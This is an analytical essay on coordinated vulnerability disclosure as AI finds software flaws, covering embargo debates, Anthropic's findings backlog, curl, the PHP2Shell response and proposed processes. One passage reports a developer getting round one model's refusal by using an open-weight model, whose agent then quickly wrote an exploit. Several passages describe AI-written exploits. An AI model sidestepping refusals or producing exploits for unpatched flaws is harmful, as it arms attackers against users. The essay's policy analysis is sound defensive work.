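Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, defended a slower process in October. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argued that however fast AI is, disclosure still needs a process that people run and that depends on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), which appears to be a Spanish version of the same article, explains that specialists still have to confirm a finding, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. Researchers, maintainers, engineers and users have to coordinate this work, and they will only do so if they trust each other.

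Red Hat has some evidence of how much of this work falls to people. By noon on 12 May, its customers had opened 1,132 support cases about a flaw called Copy Fail, and the total later passed 1,300. According to Red Hat, some of these customers depended on poorly supported applications that tend to break when the operating system changes. A faster patch doesn't help them much. The cases show that installing updates is slow, but not that longer secrecy would have protected anyone. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in embargoes, since a distributor that hears about a flaw early can have an update ready on the day of publication.

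### Doubts about secrecy

When Filippo Valsorda led the security team for the Go programming language, he told new members that security reports were special. Maintainers may ignore an ordinary bug report, but he said a security researcher offered two scarce things, knowledge of a flaw and silence until it was fixed, and the project owed a prompt answer and public credit in return.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that these reports no longer offer maintainers anything scarce, because maintainers can run the same models as researchers. Attackers can run them too, so they don't need to wait for publication. The hard part is now telling real flaws from false ones, and a stranger's report does little to help, because the maintainer has to check it as carefully as a model's output. Valsorda would rather spend the time sorting findings, fixing flaws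 quickly and preventing new ones.

He concedes that it is only "sort of" true that anyone can run such models, and he expected open models to catch up within one to three months. Only days before, he had thought that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were going too far when they stopped taking security reports for a month.

Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. If so, publishing a confirmed report with a working test case would save them that work. His argument is therefore much stronger for raw, unchecked reports than for the kind that Anthropic and Project Zero send.

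Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, had raised a similar doubt in April on oss-security, a public mailing list. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found through AI-assisted research, and to stop working in secret. He gave three practical reasons in a later message in the same thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). Handling so many reports privately was causing accidental leaks, overworked developers were pasting secret details into public AI services, and publishing at once would let the wider community help with the repairs.

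In response to the worry about AI services, colleagues pointed out that some providers promise in business contracts not to learn from a customer's prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, twice as long as OpenStack's longest embargo. Greg Dahlman objected to the assumption that all AI-found flaws are easy to find. A small model on a Mac Mini can find some of them, but others might cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. He also thought that dropping embargoes would slow repairs, because false emergencies would keep interrupting developers' work. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for now, but only where they were necessary.

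In a message that Renaud Allard quoted with approval, the long-standing Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Tarreau merges the fix quickly and leaves unneeded details out of its public description. Yves-Alexis Perez, whose objection appears in a reply by Greg KH, pointed out that omitting these details also hides security fixes from people who build other products on the code, so they miss some.

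The kernel project has since moved a long way towards Tarreau's view. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". The project's documentation tells people who find flaws with AI to treat them as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers, with a reproduction they've verified.

In October, curl chose a narrower rule. It takes reports of low and medium severity through its public bug tracker and still handles the worse ones privately. Bressers (2026) praises this decision in *Dear Open Source Developers*. Secret repairs are hard on volunteers, who can't use the project's public repository, automatic tests or usual reviewers and have to remember who knows about which flaw. Bressers admits that his hopes for the public approach are speculation.

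On 5 November, curl received one email listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects that sign up for it. Anthropic's analysis had rated one as medium and the rest as low, so under the new rule curl could handle all of them in public. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that if curl had not asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the flaws and reported them separately. Anthropic's own shorter deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner's findings, because no person reviews them first.

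### A rumour as a starting point

Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software written in the OCaml programming language, thinks secrecy can fail even when nobody leaks the details. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. This type of flaw lets a visitor request files outside the folder the server is supposed to share.

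He received the report privately in August from someone who had found the flaw with Claude Fable. Before studying the patch, he asked his own AI tools to look for problems in how the library handled file paths. Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws. His agent wrote an exploit for a local server in under a minute. He then posted the proposed fix publicly for others to review. About ten minutes later, his website was getting requests that matched the flaw.

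Madhavapeddy concludes that an attacker's agent needs only a rough idea of where to look, which a question on a mailing list or an odd code change could provide. His experiment with DeepSeek supports this better than the requests to his website do. Knowing the library and the type of flaw was enough in the experiment, although he is also an expert on the code. The requests came after he had published the fix, so they are evidence about attackers who read patches. They may also have been a coincidence, because automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, and he does not say how many such requests he normally gets.

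If he is right, Google's disclosure practices may help attackers somewhat. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor and the product about a week after each report. The name narrows the search very little for a browser with millions of lines of code, but it narrows it a great deal for a small library like cohttp.

### What each side can reply

Supporters of deadlines can tell OpenAI that a vendor with no deadline can postpone a repair indefinitely while its customers don't know they are at risk. They can tell people who would drop secrecy that even 30 days gives a project time to repair the flaws that are expensive to find.

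Those who think the people fixing the software should set the timing can argue that publishing a flaw does not fix it. PHP's developers, for example, needed 58 days to release fixes for flaws that Wiz Research had reported, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. With a 30-day deadline and no extension, attackers would have had the details for four weeks before users had a fix. Publishing on the first day would have given attackers even longer.

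Opponents of embargoes have a good reply to both. Secrecy takes up the time of the few people who can write the fix and keeps everyone else from helping. If attackers already know about the flaw, keeping it secret doesn't benefit users.

Most of these arguments depend on facts that people on the different sides estimate very differently.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery was a reason for deadlines long before AI could find flaws, and Project Zero cited it in 2019. It has since become more common, though it is unclear by how much. Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said in the spring that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He added that duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, saw different groups report the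 same flaw within days. Clemens Lang, from Red Hat's cryptography team, also saw independent duplicates during embargoes.

A contributor to the thread posting as ROI AI disagreed. OpenStack had not called any of their dozen reports a duplicate. That counts against a very high duplicate rate, since twelve reports in a row without a duplicate would be nearly impossible if half of all reports had one. But if one report in ten had a duplicate, this would still happen about 28% of the time.

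These people all agree that duplicates occur, but none of them say what share of reports have one. The kernel is among the most heavily searched programs, so its duplicate rate is probably higher than an obscure library's. However, attackers don't report the flaws they find, so maintainers don't see those duplicates.

The rate matters less for the choice of deadline than one might think. Suppose that for half of all flaws, a second person finds the flaw within 90 days, and that the chance is the same every day. The chance that someone does so within *t* days is then:

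1 − 0.5^(*t*/90)

This comes to about 21% for 30 days. A deadline that brings the repair forward from day 90 to day 30 cuts the risk of rediscovery from 50% to 21%. But if the repair takes 58 days whatever the finder does, publishing on day 30 lets every attacker read about the flaw four weeks before it is repaired. Without publication, there would be only a 19% chance of someone else finding it in those four weeks, and that person might be honest.

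So even frequent rediscovery justifies a short deadline only if the deadline speeds up repairs or users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature. The 50% figure is invented, but a lower one would make early publication look worse.

### How fast attackers use what they learn

Google now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, so it sees no point in withholding the details once the patch is out. Anthropic still thinks a 30-day wait is useful. Madhavapeddy's examples support Google's view. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after it was announced, although nobody had published a proof of concept. The first attempt on Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, came after 20 hours.

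He also cites an average time to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018–19. But these averages can include only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Attackers seem to choose few flaws, as in Mosk's data on the Glasswing firms, but to exploit those quickly.

Madhavapeddy mentions an older experiment that supports secrecy more than he suggests. In it, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their official descriptions, but only 7% without them. His own test shows that today's models need much less help, but a good description probably still saves an attacker a lot of searching.

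Anthropic's wait may therefore protect people against attackers who can't work out a flaw from its patch, even with AI. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, was thinking of opportunistic, low-skill attacks when he argued that it now matters more for everyone to patch at the same time. Google is very likely right that the details give skilled groups little extra help once the patch is public.

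### How fast repairs can arrive

Anthropic's shorter deadlines depend heavily on AI making repairs faster. In the oss-security thread, Jeffrey Walton accepted that models could sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, but only for projects with thorough tests, because people won't check every AI-written change closely. Dahlman expected AI to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. Madhavapeddy agrees from experience. Writing a patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than writing an exploit, and the number of people who can review and release patches has not grown.

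The evidence favours the pessimists for now. Anthropic's own overdue reports and the 58 days for PHP make it hard to believe that flaws are normally repaired within 30 days. But people tend to hear about the slow cases, and Google's experience since 2014 suggests that some vendors will speed up once they face a deadline.

A patch also doesn't protect users until they install it. Google can send small updates directly to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy can't do this for cohttp because he doesn't control the servers that run it. Bagnall noted that some engineers seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own computers update curl without asking. He doubted that such different projects should all follow the same process. A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a browser that updates itself, but if software takes months to upgrade, many users will still be running the flawed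 version when the details are published.

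## Whether disclosure can keep up with AI

A disclosure deadline starts when someone reports a flaw, so it does nothing for findings that nobody has checked or sent yet. Most of what Anthropic's models have found in open-source software is still at that stage. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
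| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has produced, before anyone checks it. Some of the 37,966 candidates will turn out to be harmless.

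Six outside security firms try to reproduce each finding on the list, decide whether it is a real bug and write a report for the maintainer. So far they have reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. A validity rate of 94.2% is impressive for an automated tool, but it may not hold for the whole list, because Anthropic prioritises findings of high and critical severity and the reviewed part may differ from the rest.

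"Valid" also includes bugs that someone else had already reported, and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms judge whether a bug is valid before the maintainers have seen the report, and they can be wrong. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

The firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has gone on to report to the maintainers. Some of these are duplicates, which don't need reporting. But Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many real bugs because it lacks the capacity, so people at Anthropic and the firms know about flaws that the maintainers don't.

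Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings. It warns that these reports may include false positives. An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer has replied.

The 629 patches amount to about one report in eight. The final share will be higher, because Anthropic sent some of the reports only days before the count and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. However, the figure includes any patch made after the report, even if a different finder prompted it. Many users may also not have installed the patches yet.

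Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a November survey of AI vulnerability research, found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reported flaws that an outside firm had reviewed, but only 5% of those that Anthropic reported directly. The outside review probably helps, although the direct reports may also be newer or less serious.

### VulnCheck's criticism

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code calculated from the full description of a flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the hash, so Anthropic can prove what it knew and when without revealing the flaw early.

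In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch. He found only 27 fixed flaws in it, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The one CVE record that Anthropic had mentioned when it announced Mythos Preview was missing. Ten findings were still secret after the 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Several patches predated Anthropic's reports, which suggests that someone else had found those flaws first.

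Some of this is out of date. The missing record is now in the ledger, and Anthropic's definition of a patched flaw requires the patch to come after the report. But Garrity was right to doubt the deadline, since Anthropic was still keeping some overdue flaws secret in November.

He also objected that the ledger gave severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer without the measurements behind them. Anthropic had admitted that Claude rated flaws as more severe than human reviewers did, and outsiders can't tell why without those measurements. Severity will matter more from January, when it will determine whether a project gets 30 days or 45.

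Garrity's most serious point was about the backlog. At that time Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidate flaws in roughly 60 days, and he calculated that reporting the whole list at that pace would take about 2.4 years. Since then Anthropic has reported about 3,500 more, but its models have produced about 15,000 new candidates, so the number unreported has grown from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of them may not be real flaws, but people still have to check them.

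Maintainers also received duplicate reports of some flaws. In November, three of Anthropic's totals fell, including the number of reports, mainly because Anthropic found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. If one company with a central list sends duplicates, several companies that keep their findings secret from each other will send many more.

### What curl received

Maintainers first had trouble with false reports. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, complained about receiving long, confident descriptions of flaws that an AI had made up. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the reports curl received that year were about real vulnerabilities. Curl had paid more than $100,000 in bounties for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026, hoping that people would stop sending guesses if they could no longer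 earn money from them.

The reports then became much more accurate. During 2026 Stenberg described getting many good reports, mostly about flaws of low and medium severity. Better models probably explain more of this than the end of the bounty, because other projects also get accurate reports now. The maintainers of the encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97% of the reports counted in the survey.

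Accurate reports save maintainers time on checking but give them more to repair. If each report takes three hours to check, maintainers spend 60 hours checking for every real flaw when one report in twenty is real, but only six when half are. They can simply close a false report, but a real flaw needs a fix, a test, a release and a warning to users. The curl project stopped taking security reports for a month, and it now handles milder flaws in public.

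The work is also unevenly spread. Anthropic's reports average between seven and eight per project, but wolfSSL alone accounts for 13 of the CVE records Anthropic has made public.

### Repair and attack times

If disclosure were failing under the volume, vendors should be taking longer to repair flaws, and attackers should be using them sooner. Lbath and colleagues looked for both effects in ten years of public records. The number of new CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The timings hardly moved:

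| Median time | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days each year since 2016 | Same range |
| Report to fix, outside reports to Chrome | 50 days in 2020–23, 44 in 2025 | 36 to 45 days |
| CVE record to listing as attacked, CISA | 2 to 5 days each year since 2022 | Same range |
| CVE record to first public exploit code | 1 to 2 days in 2020–25 | 5 days |

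The figures on repairs are less reassuring than they look. The Zero Day Initiative's medians include only flaws that vendors fixed, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws would not raise them. The initiative also deals mostly with companies, which have paid staff. Its median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 repairs, so it may be due to chance.

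The initiative gives vendors 120 days, and the yearly medians are all just under that. Vendors may therefore be working to the deadline, in which case some could go faster. Chrome fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. That would meet even the 30-day limit Anthropic plans, but few open-source projects have Google's engineering resources.

The attack figures seem to contradict what some maintainers have seen. Anil Madhavapeddy got suspicious requests about ten minutes after he posted the cohttp fix. In laboratory tests, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of a public patch. Mandiant estimates that, on average, the first attack in 2025 came a week before the patch.

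These claims can all be true. CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be days after the attack itself, so we can't use its catalogue to tell an attack after ten minutes from one after ten hours. We can also learn little about the fastest cases from a median. In each year since 2022, CISA listed 24 to 30% of the flaws in the sample on or before the day their record appeared, so some attackers have been ahead of the defenders for years. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average, from 63 days to 5, had happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

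The anecdotes are a good reason to patch public servers within hours, but they are weak evidence that attacks in general have sped up. The survey is better evidence, though its data on listed attacks cover only records published up to mid-July 2026. The researchers could not tell whether defenders had coped with the extra flaws or attackers had not yet started using AI at scale.

### PHP2Shell

The most severe test so far came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. In one of them, if a visitor's request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP can leave data half-finished and later treat it as complete. This may let the visitor run commands on the server without logging in.

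The history of this flaw goes back to an outside security audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation of why nobody fixed it. Each possible repair risked breaking existing programs or creating new problems, the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy, and nobody knew how to use the bug to run code.

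In August 2026 the security company Calif found two PHP flaws while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a programme for open-source projects. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Wiz and others verified Calif's work. Wiz had also found both flaws independently. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. For comparison, they cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year.

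AI therefore found new bugs and also turned an old one, which maintainers had reasonably put aside, into an emergency. Other projects have left similar bugs unfixed because nobody could exploit them, and their maintainers may now have to review those bugs again.

The private preparation lasted about two months. According to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of the response, PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections. The maintainers planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October.

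The plan began to fail the weekend before. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)). On 20 October news of the flaws leaked in several places, as Alexandre Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, describes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. Someone posted about the flaws anonymously on Hacker News and deleted the post, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of Calif's exploit tool and a short video also leaked. Then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

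PHP moved the release to 21 October. In its advance notice, it reserved the right to publish even sooner if details came out or attacks began, as quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, shipped the fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports. Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, an early fix protects one company's customers while letting attackers compare it with the old version.

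The leak didn't help ordinary operators much either. It was correct about the severity, but Daubois says most of the practical details were wrong. People kept recommending one PHP setting as the fix, and nobody mentioned the measure that would have worked.

On the day of the release, operators had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

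OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) examines the timing more closely, using a network of decoy servers. The first request that looked like an exploit arrived about 16 hours before the patch, and a second type of attack appeared a little over two hours after it. Nine internet addresses sent such requests during the first two days. Nobody could break into the decoys, so they recorded only attempts.

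By 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that mass hacks had largely not happened. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The precautions may have prevented the hacks, so their absence doesn't settle the question. The exploit may also have been less general than people feared. The finders had a complete version for only one common set-up, PHP with the Apache web server. They expected other set-ups to be vulnerable but had not proved it.

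According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is plausible, since the first known attempt to exploit them came about two months after Calif's discovery. But the attempt came three days before the public leak, so either someone had found the flaws independently or information about them had already got out.

The repairs were not finished on 21 October. Two days later another serious PHP flaw became public, and users waited about four weeks for the update expected to fix it (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Some of the best-equipped teams in the world had prepared for two months, but the repair of PHP2Shell was incomplete and led to one of the seven critical flaws that PHP patched in November (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

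### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice. A distributor can adapt the fix to older versions, for example, and a security company can write filters that block the attack.
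3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA and two White House bodies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations learn of a flaw before it is made public. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only the information it needs for its job, which can range from warning signs in network logs to a working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if attacks begin, if the flaw leaks, if a public code change reveals it, or if slow repairs are putting users at risk.

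The plan's main weakness is the number of people it involves. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is then:

1 − 0.99^*n*

This comes to about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why the plan should keep the fourth stage short. A leak can end secrecy a whole month early if 200 organisations hear about a flaw a month ahead, but only a day early if they hear on the last day. PHP's release moved by only one day, so the preparation was mostly complete when the flaw leaked.

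A small web agency will probably never qualify for early notice, although it may run hundreds of PHP sites. It would benefit more from an announcement that gives the exact release time and a temporary measure that works. PHP gave the time, but the temporary measure that circulated in rumours didn't work. The plan could include a short defensive notice, prepared in advance, to publish as soon as a leak occurs.

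OpenAI left several questions open, including how long secrecy should last and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch systems they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. That seems acceptable if they can prove their authority. OpenAI's longer-term idea is to scan the internet constantly and either alert owners or patch their systems. Alerts raise few problems, but patching a stranger's server without permission is unauthorised access in most countries, and a faulty patch could take the site down.

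### A proposal to tie permission to evidence

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of approvals that become outdated as the facts change during a long case. For example, after someone approves sending a warning to ten hosting companies, testers may learn that the flaw affects more versions, or somebody may add an exploit to the message. People may still act on the original approval even though it no longer fits the situation.

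Their system, FedTrust-CVDv2, gives every version of the evidence its own digital fingerprint. A human approval applies to one fingerprint, one action, one exact message and one list of recipients, and it expires. Software lets the action go ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

Permit = I ∧ E ∧ V ∧ H ∧ B ∧ F ∧ C

The symbol ∧ means "and". I stands for eligible participants, E for evidence that is current and in scope, V for adequate verification, H for human approval, B for an exact match between the approval and the request, F for a case status that still allows the action, and C for institutional requirements, such as the rules on who may publish a CVE record. An AI can summarise the evidence or draft a fix, but it can't give approval or extend an embargo.

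Under one useful verification rule, a separate organisation runs the test on the vulnerable version, on a harmless comparison and, if there is one, on the repaired version. The result counts only if the test shows the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the others. This would catch a test that reports a flaw in everything, as some of the small models did with the repaired FreeBSD code. It might not reveal an incomplete fix, because the repaired version can pass the original test while a slightly different attack still works.

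Syed and Khan tested the system on 675 cases they constructed. It accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. When they removed safeguards one at a time, each removal let through between 25 and 75 invalid cases. These results confirm that the software follows its rules, but they are weak evidence that the rules would help in practice, because the same people wrote the rules and the invalid cases.

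The proposal would also have done little about the main failure in October, because people who had legitimately learned about a flaw could still have talked about it. Syed and Khan acknowledge this and don't claim that their system would have prevented the early attacks. It might be more useful for routine reports, where an AI could otherwise send hundreds of messages based on one outdated approval.

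### Slower reporting and ready-made fixes

Anthropic already limits how fast it sends reports, based on how serious the flaws are and how busy the maintainers are. Suppose it has found 60 real flaws in a project that can repair five a month. The repairs will take a year whether the maintainers get all 60 reports today or five each month. Pacing the reports lets them fix the worst flaws first without being flooded with reports, and keeps the disclosure deadline for the last flaws from passing before anyone could have started on them.

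However, pacing reports also hides the delay, because the deadline starts only when a flaw is reported. Anthropic can keep a flaw secret for months before the 30- or 45-day deadline begins, and users are exposed for that whole time if an attacker finds it too. Anthropic could reduce the problem by telling each project how many confirmed flaws are waiting and how severe they are. The maintainers could then ask for the reports sooner, look for help or warn the companies that depend on the project.

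Reports also do better when someone prepares them individually or builds the reporting into a project's normal work. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix:

| Programme | How it reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent | Selected reports | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, an automatic testing service | Within the project's own workflow | 71% within 90 days |
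| syzbot, an automatic tester for Linux | In bulk | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after an outside review | In bulk | 25% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | In bulk | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 5% |

Big Sleep's 94% shows that maintainers don't ignore flaws just because an AI found them. Syzbot's low share dates from before language models, so sending large numbers of reports was already a problem. But the programmes differ in their targets and in the age and severity of the flaws they report. Big Sleep had sent only 87 reports, while Anthropic had sent more than 5,000. If Anthropic sent that few, its share would probably rise, but most of the flaws it found would stay unreported.

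A proposed fix addresses the shortage more directly, because a maintainer can usually review a good patch faster than write one. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme in the survey and every Linux patch that one AI agent had adapted to older versions. However, the survey rates the evidence for AI patches with human review as only moderate, and reports one test in which a model working alone introduced new flaws. The incomplete PHP2Shell repair shows that careful human teams also miss things. A proposed patch should therefore come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and with the results of a search for related attacks.

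Anthropic includes patches where it can, but maintainers have fixed only a quarter of its reviewed reports. Someone has to decide whether each patch fits the rest of the program, and most projects have few people who can. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), started in June with the security company Trail of Bits, tries to add such people. Trail of Bits engineers review the findings and help with the repairs. So far, maintainers have fixed 24% of the programme's reports, about the same share as Anthropic's, although many of the reports are recent.

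A response team shared by many projects could take over much of the remaining work, such as removing duplicates, reproducing flaws, adapting fixes to old versions and keeping distributors informed. It would gain much more experience of this work than volunteers who face one emergency every few years. But it would also know about unrepaired flaws in many programs, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. It should therefore keep each case separate and delete exploits when it no longer needs them.

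A shared team could not make every decision for the maintainers. At PHP, a small group of volunteers and paid contractors reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict, and outsiders could help with that. But work on fixing the 2024 bug stalled partly because PHP's security team struggled to choose between several risky options. A shared team can test each option and estimate how many programs it would affect, though someone who knows the project still has to choose. Paying for more of that person's time may help more than sending further reports.

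## What owners owe others after auditing their own code

The disclosure policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cover flaws in other people's software. An owner that audits its own code is both the finder and the vendor, so it has nobody to report to and no outsider's deadline to meet. If it leaves a flaw unfixed and undisclosed for a year, usually nobody outside will know.

An owner's duties to others depend mostly on who has to act before the repair protects people. The online shop can repair its invoice page without anyone else's help. Once the missing check is on the server, every customer is protected and would have nothing to do in response to an advisory. But the shop should search its logs for anyone who opened other people's invoices before the repair. If somebody did, the shop has had a data breach. EU data protection law then gives it 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the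 breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it may have to tell the customers too.

If the shop also sold its software to other shops, which ran it on their own servers, the repair would not protect them until they installed it. They would need to know that an update exists, which versions have the flaw and how urgent the update is.

Some companies host a program and also distribute it for users to run themselves. They can fix the hosted version first, but they should have the update ready for those users at about the same time, because a change in how the hosted version behaves can reveal the flaw.

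Owners owe outsiders least when they catch a flaw before release, because no user has run the flawed code and nobody needs a warning. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that AI checks on new Chrome code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May.

### Fixing silently or publishing an advisory

A vendor that repairs a shipped product can include the fix in an ordinary update without mentioning it. The best argument for not mentioning it is that an advisory helps attackers find customers who haven't updated. Mosk cites a 2012 study that found attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Customers who get updates automatically may not need to know about the flaw.

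Advisories also take up customers' time. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI-assisted discovery in 2026 "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn’t finding more needles", because few of the published flaws affect most organisations. That may be too pessimistic, since when a vendor fixes a flaw before any attacker finds it, nobody learns whether attackers would have used it.

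The case against silence is that many customers don't install every update, and they can't judge the risk of waiting without knowing what an update repairs. VMware, which makes software for running virtual machines, found a flaw in its vCenter product in 2017 and fixed it without issuing a CVE record. Researchers later confirmed that some versions were still vulnerable. VMware told The Daily Swig that it had issued no record because its own staff had found the flaw, and that current versions didn't have it. But customers still running older versions had been given no reason to update quickly.

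Fixing a flaw silently also hides less from attackers than it used to, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out. Firefox's source code is open, which makes the comparison easier, but AI systems can also analyse compiled programs. When a vendor silently fixes a flaw in a widely used product, it avoids some embarrassment, but its customers may remain unaware of the flaw for longer than capable attackers do.

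Browser makers disclose that a flaw exists but hold back the details for a time. Google may restrict access to Chrome's bug reports until most users have the update. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed reports private for several months after the fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) released a small sample of these reports early to encourage other projects to start using AI on their own code.

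This is a good compromise for any product that customers have to update. Customers learn immediately that they should act, while attackers have to work out the details of the flaw from the patch.

### What the CVE rules ask for

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, apply to organisations that can issue CVE identifiers. Many large vendors can issue them for their own products. The programme is voluntary and doesn't impose a particular disclosure policy.

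Under the rules, a vendor should publish a flaw and give it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. This includes flaws the vendor found itself. VMware's reason for issuing no record would therefore conflict with the current recommendation, since customers with older versions had to update.

But "should" in these rules marks a recommendation, so a vendor that fixes a flaw silently and issues no identifier breaks no mandatory rule. The mandatory rule is that a vendor must not assign an identifier to a flaw it doesn't intend to publish, unless someone else has published it or is expected to.

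The vendor loses this control once somebody else makes the flaw public. If the vendor then refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the body that oversees the vendor must decide whether the flaw is real and, if it is, have another organisation assign one.

Hosted services can have CVE records, and a vendor can't refuse one just because the product runs in the cloud. A tag marks records for products that exist only as hosted services. The shop's invoice flaw probably wouldn't need a CVE record, but the same flaw in a payroll service might, because thousands of employers would have to consider whether someone had seen their staff's data.

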